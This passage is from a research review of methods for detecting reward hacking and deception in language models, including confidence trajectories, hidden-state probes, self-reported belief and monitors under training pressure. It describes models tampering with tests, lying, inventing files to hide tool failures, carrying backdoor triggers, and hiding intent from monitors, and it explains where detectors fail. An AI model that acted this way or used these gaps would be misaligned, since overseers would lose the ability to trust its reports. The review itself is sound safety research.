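The TRACE score measures reward over the course of a trace, and reward can differ sharply from confidence. Suppose the grader accepts any negative number, and the five forced answers at one cut are −3, −8, −17, −20 and −41. The average reward is 1, but no two answers agree, so answer entropy is at its maximum for five answers (1.61 nats). A model can also be confident throughout the trace in an answer that the grader rejects, and its reward is then zero.

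Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested confidence itself. Their framework, ConfLens, measures confidence after each step of the trace and uses the area under the resulting curve as its score. They studied three kinds of shortcut. In the first, they gave a model with no special training the Stanford professor hint, which here always named the right answer. For the other two, they used models trained with a hidden hint in the prompt and models trained with a flawed grader, which in maths accepted any multiple of five.

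The table shows how well the area separated shortcut traces from honest ones in maths, for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Measure of confidence (AUROC) | Professor's hint | Hidden hint | Flawed grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Entropy of the next token once the answer begins | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |
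| Confidence stated by the model | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |

Confidence tended to be high early in shortcut traces and to rise more gradually in honest ones. The probability of the true answer was a good signal of shortcuts with hints, which point to that answer. It did far worse than chance with the flawed grader, because the hacking model was going to answer with a multiple of five and the true answer stayed unlikely. Using this probability also requires an answer key. The model's stated confidence was useful only for the professor's hint.

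For the entropy measure, the researchers add the words that open an answer and record the model's uncertainty about the next token. This requires neither an answer key nor repeated sampling. The measure's AUROC for the flawed grader is 0.904 in one table of the paper and 0.928 in another. In code, its AUROC was lower, at 0.637 for the professor's hint and about 0.77 in the other two settings.

Early confidence was thus a much better sign of a shortcut when the model had learned to use that shortcut in training. For the professor's hint in maths, no measure exceeded 0.784. This setting is closest to the experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who found that the shape of the trajectory did not reliably reveal a hint that the trace left out. The honest group may also have contained many easy questions, on which the model's confidence was high from the start.

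Zhang and colleagues also report results for TRACE. In maths, its figures match those for agreement among sampled answers to three decimal places in all three settings. Reward and agreement could produce similar rankings, but an exact match in every setting suggests that the researchers may have used the same scores for both. If so, the maths results measure how well agreement works and do not independently test TRACE. In code, where the figures differ, TRACE's AUROC was 0.601 for the professor's hint, 0.708 for the hidden hint and 0.759 for the flawed grader.

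### A hacking signal that peaks at different times

TRACE and ConfLens both rely on the assumption that cheating shows up early. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tracked a more direct signal in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* and found that its timing depended on the model.

They worked with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. For each model, they trained one adapter, a small set of added weights, on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained a linear classifier on the features in each monitored layer to tell which adapter had produced a token. The classifier's output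 at each token estimates the probability of hacking.

The researchers then trained more adapters on data with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples and plotted the average signal over reasoning traces of 64 to 512 tokens.

| Model | Hacking signal over the trace |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | High early, then falls |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rises towards the end |
| Falcon3-7B | Rises late with 5% or 10% hacking data; more even with larger shares |

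These patterns held across the different trace lengths. A monitor that looked for an early peak would suit Llama but could miss hacking in Qwen. For Falcon, the right rule would depend on the training data, which an operator may not know. The curves are averages over many prompts, so individual traces may vary even more.

The classifiers' labels counted every token from the hacking adapter as hacking, even in harmless passages, so the classifiers may partly have learned differences in writing style between the two sets of training data. If so, a peak in the curves may mark where the styles differ most rather than where the model decides to cheat.

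Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor averages the signal over all tokens and layers and flags a response when the average reaches 0.5, so its decisions don't use the timing. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements, the monitor's F1 scores ranged from 0.760 to 0.961 for adapters trained on at least some hacking data. The answers were given without a reasoning trace, so these scores don't show whether the shape of the signal over a trace helps.

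### How much the pooling method matters

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to combine evidence from different tokens. Qwen3-8B attempted programming-contest problems in up to three rounds of at most 600 tokens each. It could edit the test file in some runs and only read it in others. The prompts encouraged cheating by telling the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary".

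GPT-5.4 labelled a run as a hack if the final files showed hard-coded outputs, tampering with the tests or a similar shortcut, whether or not it worked. Jiang and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each problem and averaged it over the 239 test problems that had both hacks and honest attempts, so differences between problems can't explain the results.

The highest score, 0.998, comes from a version that runs the model again over the finished files instead of following the signal as the model writes. The monitors in the table below do follow it during writing, and they all read hidden states from the last round. The middle column shows how well they did when trained on both runs with editable tests and runs with read-only tests. The right-hand column shows how well they did when trained only on runs with editable tests, where most hacks involved tampering, and tested only on runs with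 read-only tests, where the model could cheat only in its solution.

| Evidence used | All test problems | New kind of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.971 | 0.592 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.974 | 0.785 |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 0.982 | 0.671 |
| Highest average over any 32 tokens | 0.983 | 0.770 |
| Average of the eight highest token scores | 0.987 | 0.959 |

When the training data covered the kinds of cheating being tested, using only the last token worked nearly as well as the best alternative, so the shape of a trajectory could add little. When the kind of cheating was not in the training data, the choice of method mattered a great deal. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found a similar pattern for harmful answers, where using the whole trajectory helped mainly when the static probe was weak.

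The best method in the table uses only the eight highest scores and ignores their order, so its advantage comes from finding strong evidence anywhere in the text, not from a pattern of rises and falls. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the learned weighted average did better, with 0.939 compared to 0.920 for the eight highest scores and 0.894 for the best 32-token average.

Length can't explain these results. A longer response gives a monitor more chances to find high scores, as with DeepConf's lowest group confidence, but on problems with editable tests, the hacks tended to have shorter final rounds. Ranking by shortness alone would give an AUROC of 0.784 on those problems, well below the 0.981 from the eight highest scores.

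The task was also easier than finding a hack hidden behind a plausible reasoning trace, because the monitor read the code as the model wrote it, including any edits to the tests. Where the tests were read-only, 93% of the cheating solutions had a comment naming the shortcut. A simple classifier using 22 features of the finished files scored 0.985 over all the test problems, almost the same as the best monitor in the table. Adding these features to three of the hidden-state scores raised the AUROC to 0.997.

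A monitor that reads hidden states can start before the files are finished. Jiang and colleagues did this on unfinished final rounds with the monitor that uses the eight highest scores.

| Share of the final round | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 100% | 0.981 | 0.997 |

With editable tests, most of the signal was available within about the first 60 tokens. Some of it may have come from earlier rounds, since the hidden states depend on everything the model has read and written. With read-only tests, the monitor had little signal until the model had written much of its solution. As in Wilhelm and colleagues' study, hacking did not become visible at a single point, but here the timing varied within one model, depending on the kind of cheating.

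Jiang and colleagues also found that a monitor trained only on successful hacks can fail badly. On problems with editable tests, these monitors had within-problem AUROCs of 0.133 to 0.650 for detecting all attempts to cheat, and most were below chance. Training on all attempts raised the range to 0.946 to 0.998. TRACE may also miss failed attempts. Wang, Joshi and colleagues applied TRACE only to responses that earned the full reward, and a model that tries to cheat and fails may never secure the reward at any point in its trace, which would leave no early reward to detect.

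## Whether uncertainty gives deception away

A model that exploits a loophole often secures its reward early, and this can show in its confidence trajectory. Lying may not show in the same way. A model that has worked out the right answer can be confident that it is correct and also confident, throughout the trace, that it will report a different one.

Lying can still add some uncertainty, because a question usually has one true answer and several false ones. Here are three hypothetical models answering a question with four options.

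| Model | Probabilities, true answer first | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Lying, with one falsehood chosen | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Lying, with no falsehood chosen yet | 0.01, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.14 |

The entropy in the last row is high only while the model is still choosing which falsehood to tell. It would appear in the trajectory as a temporary rise in entropy and would not change the final confidence.

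Models differ in whether they stay confident when stating a falsehood. Asad and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer's tokens on questions with two options, where a model told to answer falsely has only one false answer to choose. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average was 0.975 with an ordinary prompt and 0.965 to 0.970 with prompts that demanded a false answer, so final confidence would give a monitor almost no help in detecting the deception. For Qwen3-32B, the average fell from 0.973 with an ordinary prompt to between 0.767 and 0.853 with prompts that demanded a false answer.

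### Asking a model about belief and commitment

In their main experiment, Asad and colleagues tested those two models and GLM-4.7-Flash on three benchmarks. They used 100 two-option ethical dilemmas from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench in which a goal or outside pressure conflicts with honesty, and 334 items from MASK about known facts and disinformation. Each model answered every item under five system prompts.

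| Prompt | Answer requested | Delivery requested |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Whatever the reasoning supports | None specified |
| Persuasive | Factually correct | As persuasive as possible |
| Plain Falsehood | Factually incorrect | Plain, with no added authority |
| Credible Falsehood | Factually incorrect | Honest-seeming |
| Inflated Falsehood | Factually incorrect | Honest-seeming, with maximum certainty |

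The model then rated its own answer on two ten-step scales, converted to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. One rating was its reported belief in the answer. The other was commitment, or how firmly the model reported that it could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not the answer was true.

GPT-5-Nano labeled which responses were deceptive. Its input included the question, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, but not the ratings. The deceptive label required evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead, not just a wrong answer. Human annotators agreed with 94% of its deceptive labels, and it flagged 89% of the responses they labeled deceptive. Labels from three other language models matched its labels on 70% to 82% of a separate sample.

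On ThoughtCrime, the models almost never deceived unless the prompt required a falsehood. On the other two benchmarks, they deceived even with the Neutral prompt. GLM deceived in 57% of its DeceptionBench responses, Qwen in 47% and GPT-OSS in 11%. On MASK, the rates were 22%, 27% and 8%, respectively.

The paper calls this emergent deception, but some of its scenarios include a request to deceive. In one, the model plays a salesperson with a counterfeit luxury item, and the user asks how to make customers believe it is authentic. Qwen suggested a description that implied luxury without naming a brand, and rated its commitment at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05.

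The table shows the average ratings with the Neutral prompt.

| Model and benchmark | Deceptive: belief | Deceptive: commitment | Other: belief | Other: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.348 | 0.559 | 0.808 | 0.736 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.255 | 0.462 | 0.714 | 0.631 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.582 | 0.610 | 0.803 | 0.633 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.260 | 0.568 | 0.748 | 0.638 |

Belief exceeded commitment in non-deceptive responses. In deceptive responses, belief was much lower while commitment fell less, leaving commitment higher than belief. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same reversal, though only slightly on DeceptionBench. GPT-OSS gave too few deceptive responses for a reliable comparison.

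Commitment is also easy to raise. On ThoughtCrime, changing the prompt from Credible to Inflated Falsehood raised Qwen's commitment to its deceptive answers from 0.438 to 0.850, while its belief in them went from 0.073 to 0.054. Training Qwen to prefer unethical options, with no confidence ratings in the training data, raised its commitment by about 0.10 on the other two benchmarks and left its average belief unchanged.

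This matters to users because responses with higher commitment tend to be more convincing. Annotators compared pairs of deceptive responses to the same item, and in 37 of 47 usable comparisons they judged the one with higher commitment more likely to influence them. The responses in each pair also differed in wording and content, so commitment may not explain the annotators' choices.

### Low belief as a warning sign

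A monitor could treat low reported belief as a sign of deception. The AUROC figures below are for responses to prompts that didn't request a falsehood.

| Model and benchmark | Low belief | Low commitment | Low token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.884 | 0.732 | 0.603 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.864 | 0.723 | 0.608 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.716 | 0.558 | 0.522 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.825 | 0.649 | 0.737 |
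| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 0.600 | 0.504 | 0.754 |
| GPT-OSS, MASK | 0.677 | 0.543 | – |

Token probability here is the average probability of the tokens the model wrote. It did worse than belief for Qwen and GLM, and better for GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, where the estimate rests on only 33 deceptive responses. Asad and colleagues report scores of up to 0.99 after pooling all five prompts. Because some prompts required a false answer, those scores partly reflect how well a measure identifies the prompt the model received.

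The low ratings don't depend on the original conversation. To test whether the model was just repeating its instructions, the researchers showed the same model only the question and its answer in a new conversation and asked for its belief again. Qwen and GLM gave their deceptive answers to the Neutral prompt an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers.

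It is less clear that the ratings are specific to deception. The labelling rules generally counted responses that matched the reference answer as non-deceptive, so the comparison group presumably contained many correct answers. A rating that only separated right answers from wrong ones would then also score well. The study does not compare lies with honest mistakes, a comparison needed to show whether a monitor can tell deception from ignorance.

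The belief question also suits many DeceptionBench items poorly. A sales strategy for counterfeit goods isn't a factual claim, so a rating of "almost certainly incorrect" may express disapproval of the advice rather than disbelief. The AUROC also pools different scenarios. If some scenarios nearly always produce both deception and low ratings, a score could get a high AUROC by tracking the scenario, much as confidence scores can do well by tracking question difficulty.

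Even so, asking a model how strongly it believes its answer doesn't require access to token probabilities or hidden states, and it worked better than the alternatives in Qwen and GLM. But it depends on the model's cooperation. GPT-OSS gave a usable commitment rating in fewer than half of its DeceptionBench responses to the Neutral prompt, and some models trained to answer falsely on a hidden trigger report high belief in those answers.

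Asad and colleagues measured reported belief with a single rating at the end of the response, so their data do not show how it changed along the way. Researchers could track that change by asking for a rating after successive prefixes.

### Token entropy moves both ways

The same study measured how average token entropy changed when the prompt required a falsehood. The table compares each response's entropy, in nats, with that of the same model's response to the same item under the Neutral prompt.

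| Model and benchmark | Plain Falsehood | Credible Falsehood | Inflated Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ThoughtCrime | −0.135 | −0.055 | −0.070 |
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | −0.452 | −0.003 | −0.052 |
| Qwen, MASK | +0.125 | +0.037 | +0.023 |
| GPT-OSS, ThoughtCrime | +0.155 | +0.226 | +0.181 |
| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | +0.146 | +0.140 | +0.106 |
| GPT-OSS, MASK | +0.098 | +0.094 | +0.086 |
| GLM, ThoughtCrime | +0.042 | +0.073 | +0.083 |
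| GLM, DeceptionBench | −0.008 | +0.006 | +0.007 |
| GLM, MASK | +0.004 | +0.024 | +0.033 |

GPT-OSS became less certain in every case. Qwen became more certain on ThoughtCrime, and GLM changed little outside that benchmark. A monitor that treated rising entropy as a sign of deception would suit GPT-OSS, but the signal would be reversed for Qwen on ThoughtCrime.

The largest change, Qwen's drop of 0.452 on DeceptionBench, deserves little weight. It occurred only with the Plain Falsehood prompt, and Asad and colleagues appear to leave it out of their summary because the model generated those responses differently. Their claim that the direction of the change depends on the model is based on ThoughtCrime, where the contrast is smaller but holds for all three prompts.

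These figures are averages over whole responses, including the trace, the answer and the ratings, so they are not trajectories. A short rise while the model chose a falsehood could disappear in an average over 500 tokens. The falsehood prompts also produced longer responses on average in 25 of the 27 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. Extra text can shift the average by itself if it has a different share of high-entropy tokens.

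### Longer reasoning for lies, and for indifference

Trace length has been a rival explanation for confidence scores throughout research on errors, and it also changes when a model lies. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. The system prompt told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who speaks without regard for the truth. Each model answered every question many times in each role.

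The table shows how much shorter the truth-teller's traces were.

| Model | Compared with the liar | Compared with the indifferent role |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% | 75.3% |

GPT-OSS wrote about twice as much reasoning when lying as when telling the truth, and Qwen about three times as much. The Gemma figures cover only responses with a trace. Gemma skipped its reasoning in 28.4% of responses as a truth-teller and 5.8% as a liar. Because every role faced the same questions, question difficulty can't explain these differences.

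The results for the indifferent role make it hard to attribute the extra length to deception. Morales and colleagues had expected this role to need the least reasoning, since it doesn't require keeping track of the truth. But its traces were about as long as the liar's in two models and longer in Qwen. GPT-OSS's traces roughly doubled in length in this role, even though it chose the correct answer 76.1% of the time.

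In some traces, the lying model identified the correct answer, ruled it out and then looked for a falsehood, sometimes ranking the options by how convincing they were. This may explain the extra text, and it fits the idea that the model was temporarily uncertain about which lie to tell. But the models also used some of the text to work out what the role required and whether the instruction was a test of their safety training. A model that deceived on its own initiative would have no role to interpret, so its traces might not be longer at all.

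Morales and colleagues report differences between groups of responses, but not how well length identifies a single lie. A monitor in use would also have to handle questions of varying difficulty, and a long trace could mean a hard question, a mistake or a lie. Any confidence score that falls as a trace grows, such as DeepConf's lowest group confidence, would have the same problem.

### Deceptive recommendations settle later

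Forced answers can show how a model's choice develops along the trace. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) applied them to dilemmas where honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would lose the user a raise. The model recommends one of two options, which people have labelled honest or deceptive. The study tested open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families and did not instruct them to lie.

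This measures whether a model recommends deception, not whether it deceives its user. A model that openly advises someone to keep quiet is being frank with that person, although the advice could help them mislead a third party. Asad and colleagues count a response as deceptive if it materially helps an attempt to mislead a third party, so some of these recommendations might also meet their definition.

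The models favoured the honest option in about 80% of cases before any reasoning, and reasoning usually increased its probability. Yuan and colleagues tracked this change by forcing Gemma-3-4B to answer after every sentence of its traces. They divided each trace into stretches in which the forced answer stayed honest or stayed deceptive, and found that the honest stretches were longer. In traces that ended in a deceptive recommendation, the answer switched between honest and deceptive more often and took longer to stop changing.

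The sample limits what a monitor could learn from this. The researchers kept only traces in which the answer before reasoning differed from the final one, so every trace had to switch at least once. This excludes the case that should worry an overseer most, in which a model chose deception before it started reasoning and never changed its answer. The trajectory in that case would be flat.

Yuan and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Flash pairs of traces, one honest and one deceptive, and asked it to pick the more linear one. A linear trace was one whose opening sentiment matched its final decision, with no major reversal in between. Gemini picked the honest trace in 68% of comparisons on average.

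| Model and reasoning budget | Honest trace more linear |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 2,048 tokens | 75.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B, 2,048 tokens | 73.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, 64 sentences | 67.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, 64 sentences | 57.4% |

Gemini's instructions contained one dilemma and two traces, so each pair apparently answered the same question. That makes 68% roughly comparable to a within-problem AUROC of 0.68, a modest signal that problem difficulty can't easily explain. However, this signal comes from Gemini's reading of the text, not from a measure of confidence. Presentation order also mattered. For Gemma with the 64-sentence budget, the honest trace won 75.5% of comparisons when it came first and 59% when it came second.

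The linearity of a trace may indicate whether the model departed from its default behaviour more than whether it was deceptive. The researchers suggest that a model usually starts out leaning towards honesty, so a trace that ends in deception has to change direction. If so, a model that first leaned towards deception would produce a linear trace when it deceived and a winding one when it switched to honesty.

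Similar caution applies to Yuan and colleagues' claim that deceptive answers are inherently unstable. When they sampled new traces, deceptive recommendations flipped much more often than honest ones. But a preference for honesty is enough to produce this pattern, whatever the structure of the hidden states. If a model recommends honesty in 80% of its traces for a dilemma, a new trace will reverse an honest recommendation 20% of the time and a deceptive one 80% of the time. The researchers do give separate evidence about the structure of the hidden states. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, blending the hidden states of two honest traces never brought the probability of their shared answer below one half, while blending those of two deceptive traces did so 16% of the time.

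The text of the traces was more informative than the paper suggests. Gemini predicted Gemma-3-27B's decisions from traces cut off before the decision appeared. It was right for about 97% of the traces that led to honesty and about 53% of those that led to deception. Yuan and colleagues describe the second figure as no better than chance, but as a monitor, Gemini would catch about half of the deceptive decisions while wrongly flagging only about 3% of the honest ones. It would miss the other half of the deceptive decisions, whose traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

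### Probability of deception has a direction that uncertainty lacks

*The Point of No Return* (2026) samples many continuations from each prefix, rather than forcing an answer, and records how many end in deception. It uses five environments where deception arises from incentives rather than instructions, and each environment's rules determine whether a continuation is labeled deceptive. A sentence matters if fixing it in place changes the deception rate of the continuations. The change can be gradual or abrupt.

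Answer entropy can stay the same when the leading answer changes. Similarly, the entropy of the choice between honesty and deception is 0.325 nats whether the deception rate is 0.1 or 0.9, so its starting and ending values don't show whether the rate rose or fell between them.

A monitor can recover the direction only if it knows which outcome is deceptive. People had labelled the options in the dilemmas, and the environments come with labels. In ordinary use, someone or something would first have to judge whether each possible answer is deceptive. Sampling many continuations at every prefix would also take a lot of compute.

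### Hidden states before an agent deceives

A detector can learn the missing direction from hidden states if it has labelled examples. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, using Qwen3-14B as an agent that carried out multi-step tasks with tools. Each task had an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The agent, which had not been instructed to deceive, could report the failure or hide it, for example by inventing the file.

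For each run, the researchers found the decisive step, where the agent's actions first showed whether it would be honest or deceptive. They averaged the hidden states from only the steps before it. Their detector compares this average with stored examples from honest and deceptive runs, and its score depends on which group is closer. They trained it on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, half of them deceptive.

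To see how early the signal appears, they repeated the experiment with the last few steps before the decision removed.

| Training data (AUROC) | Tested on all earlier steps | Tested with the last seven removed |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier steps | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| Last seven removed | 0.840 | 0.904 |

Across all 64 pairings of training and test windows, the AUROC ranged from 0.782 to 0.914, so what the detector learned at one stage largely carried over to the others.

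All eight detectors scored higher on the shortened runs than on the full ones, even though removing the seven steps closest to the decision should make prediction harder. This is probably because only runs with at least eight steps before the decision have any steps left after the cut. The right-hand column would then cover only long runs, most of which probably come from the two multi-stage task types, and these may be easier to classify.

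A working monitor also couldn't use these windows, because nobody can tell during a run how far away the decisive step is. It could use the whole run so far. When Li and colleagues applied the same detectors this way, the average AUROC was 0.512 after one step, about chance, and 0.800 after ten. The signal seems to build up during the run, whereas the maths-error probes did nearly as well on the first 5% of a trace. But the ten-step figure includes only runs with at least ten steps before the decision, so part of the rise may again come from a change in which runs are included.

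The researchers then used the detector to decide when to intervene. It flagged 216 of the 250 deceptive test runs and 48 of the 250 honest ones. In the flagged runs, they pushed the hidden states towards the average for honest runs while the agent continued. This made 121 of the 216 deceptive runs honest, but 13 of the 48 honest runs became deceptive. The states the detector reads therefore appear to influence the agent's behaviour.

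The detector measures how closely a run resembles earlier deceptive runs, not how uncertain the agent is, so it could respond to an agent that is fully certain of its plan. It also ignores the shape of the trajectory, because averaging the states discards their order. The study didn't include a text monitor that reads the same steps, so it isn't clear how much of the signal was visible in the agent's own words.

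### Static lie detectors and models trained to lie

Most work on detecting lies from hidden states gives each response one score. *Rift* (2026) reports nearly perfect detection this way in three small chat models playing a liar. A measure of the hidden states called residual rank was higher for the lie than for the honest answer on all 92 facts tested. A separate linear probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) distinguished lies from truths about the other two with an AUROC of 1.0.

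*Rift* names two weaknesses that bear on uncertainty as a signal. In the smallest model, residual rank failed to distinguish deception from uncertainty when lies were not compared with truths about the same facts, and a monitor never has those matched truths. The probe's perfect transfer may also come from the prompt template, which could stay the same while the subject changed.

A probe that recognises deception in finished responses may not detect it while the model is writing. Asad and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states from a model judging whether a finished response was deceptive, and it reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 on responses to new scenarios. When they applied it to hidden states from when the model wrote the responses, it scored the deceptive response higher than a non-deceptive response to the same item in 66% to 69% of pairs. Random directions in the hidden states often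 did as well or better, so the study found no evidence that the model represented its deception in this form as it wrote. The detector for agents may have succeeded because its training examples came from the agent's own work in progress.

Detection also depends on how researchers produce the lies. Asad and colleagues cite Alan Cooney and colleagues (2026), who found that detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities became substantially weaker when moved from prompted lies to models trained to lie. This casts the most doubt on the role-play results, including the finding that prompted liars produce longer traces. It casts less doubt on the detector for agents, which was trained on deception that no one had requested, but that detector has not been comparably tested on a second model.

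### Shape against final confidence

None of these studies tests whether the shape of a confidence trajectory detects deception better than the final confidence does. The features of a probe's trajectory that helped to predict harmful answers have not been tested on deception either. Li and colleagues cite *Trajectory Signatures of Deception in Large Language Models* by Viraaji Mothukuri and Reza Parizi (2026), but group it with studies that mainly instruct models to deceive or give them an incentive to.

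The dilemma experiments come closest to testing this. In the traces of Gemma-3-27B that Gemini tried to predict, the model gave its recommendation a probability above 0.9 whether the recommendation was honest or deceptive. A threshold on final confidence would therefore have had only a narrow range in which to separate the two, though they could still differ within it, for example 0.92 against 0.99. Gemma-3-4B's path to a deceptive recommendation had more switches than its path to an honest one, but that result comes from a different model and a different sample. The study reports no detection score for either the final value or the path.

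Yuan and colleagues already have much of what a direct test needs. They sampled five traces for each dilemma, and for some dilemmas these presumably include both honest and deceptive recommendations. Researchers could force an answer after every sentence of these traces and record each trace's final confidence, number of switches and settling point. They could then compute the within-problem AUROC of each measure and of trace length. They would have to keep the traces that never switch, because a model that decides to deceive before it starts reasoning may produce such traces.

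## How the signals hold up under manipulation and training pressure

A score that works in an experiment can stop working when the model or its inputs change. Someone may alter the input in a way that shifts the model's confidence. A developer may reward the signal during training, on purpose or as a side effect. Training may also change which answer the model treats as true, leaving it confident in a falsehood. A new generation of models can have different typical scores even if nobody tried to influence the monitor. These failures need separate tests because a signal can keep working under one and not another. For example, reported belief still worked after training that made a model more likely to deceive, but not after training that taught some models false answers.

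### Inputs that shift confidence

Reported belief is probably the easiest signal to shift from outside, because it is ordinary model output. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) altered prompts while trying to preserve their meaning, and measured the effect on models' stated confidence. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now old, on three question-answering benchmarks.

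The largest fall in average confidence was 30%, but typical falls were smaller. Two kinds of alteration lowered the average by 5.8 and 7.6 points across all combinations of model, benchmark and way of asking. Confidence fell on 29.3% of questions with one and 42.5% with the other, and the average drop on those questions was about 18 points. Many answers also changed, including 22% and 42% of those that had been right. A lower rating may be appropriate for a changed answer, so not all of the fall counts against the rating. Most of the defences the researchers tried did not help or made things worse.

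These alterations were designed to lower confidence, so they would cause false alarms rather than missed lies in a monitor that treats low belief as a sign of deception. Raising belief in a false answer would be more dangerous, and ordinary instructions can do this to some extent. Asad and colleagues found that asking Qwen3-32B to give a correct answer as persuasively as possible raised its belief in its deceptive MASK answers by 0.12 compared with the Neutral prompt. That is about a quarter of the usual gap in belief between its deceptive and other answers. The rise was about half as large on DeceptionBench, and GLM's ratings barely changed on either benchmark.

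Instructions can also lower belief when a response isn't deceptive. Under the prompts requiring a false answer, Qwen sometimes refused or openly labelled its answer as incorrect, and the judge did not count these responses as deceptive. Average belief in them ranged from 0.06 to 0.57, depending on the prompt and benchmark. When the researchers asked again in a new conversation without the instruction, the averages ranged from 0.47 to 0.94. Asking in a separate conversation therefore removes some false alarms, though the answer itself can still influence the rating.

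The other signals are vulnerable too. Obadinma and Zhu cite earlier attacks on uncertainty computed from token probabilities, so ignoring the model's own statements doesn't make a monitor safe. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments, planted hints changed the forced answers, and Doda's token-by-token probe flagged safe prompts that resembled harmful ones.

An input can also change how much the model writes. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote markedly less reasoning when they were told during a test that a monitor was watching. Shorter traces tend to get better scores on measures such as DeepConf's lowest group confidence, so a sentence in the prompt could improve the score without improving the reasoning. Models might also write less when they suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. If this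 suspicion changes how models write, a threshold set on test traces may not suit traces from ordinary use.

### Training that rewards the signal

In the best-known result on training pressure, OpenAI found in 2025 that its coding agent still cheated after training penalised flagged reasoning, and that the text monitor missed most of the cheating. OpenAI concluded that the agent had learned to hide its intent. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) cites several later studies that also found traces became less informative when training optimised against a monitor.

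A detection rate can fall even if the model hides nothing. Suppose an agent cheats 100 times and the monitor flags 80 of the attempts. If the penalty eliminates 75 of the flagged attempts and none of the others, 25 remain and the monitor flags only 5. The detection rate drops from 80% to 20%, but the number of undetected attempts is still 20. More than 20 undetected attempts over the same number of runs would be much stronger evidence that the agent had learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

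TRACE predicts that models will learn to evade its score in the same way, but does not test this. ERR+ already rewards models for drops in token entropy during training. A low-entropy trace from such a model is weaker evidence of sound reasoning, because the reward may have produced the drops directly.

Some signals are probably easier for training to change than others. Average token entropy depends heavily on connectives and other wording choices, so training could shift it with little change in the reasoning. Lowering a TRACE score requires the rewarded answer to become available later in the trace, which seems harder to achieve through wording alone. Probes are vulnerable in another way because training can alter the hidden states they read as well as the behaviour they are supposed to detect.

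A developer can also apply pressure indirectly, by using a confidence score to choose which traces go into the next round of training. The model then learns to produce more traces that score well, much as it would with an explicit reward. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI, restate the company's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning traces of its frontier models. Rewarding the entropy of a trace, or selecting traces by their scores, also puts pressure on the trace, even though the developer doesn't grade its words.

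### Training that teaches a false answer

A model's reported belief can reveal a lie only if the model rates the lie as unlikely to be true. Asad and colleagues tested models for which this may not hold. Training had given these models backdoors, which are behaviours tied to a particular trigger. The models answered yes-or-no factual questions correctly unless the message contained an irrelevant detail, such as a female name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp, in which case they gave the opposite answer. No prompt told them to lie or to change their stated confidence.

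The researchers ran 200 ordinary and 200 triggered prompts for each of twelve combinations of model and trigger. They analysed the six in which the backdoor worked reliably and the models gave enough usable ratings. These six used Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and together produced 877 false answers.

With the female-name trigger, average belief in the false answers was 0.844 for Gemma and 0.866 for Qwen. For that version of Qwen, reported belief, commitment (how firmly the model would defend an answer) and token probability were all not much better than chance at separating false answers from true ones, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. Results for the other combinations varied, so not every backdoor makes the belief signal this uninformative.

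The same researchers got a very different result when they trained Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 examples that favoured the unethical option. Shown one deceptive and one non-deceptive response to a DeceptionBench scenario, the model predicted that it would give the deceptive one 73.5% of the time, up from 31.0% before training. But it still recognised deceptive responses as deceptive at least 95% of the time, and its belief ratings remained informative.

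| Average belief on DeceptionBench, Neutral prompt | Deceptive | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.359 | 0.797 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.210 | 0.861 |

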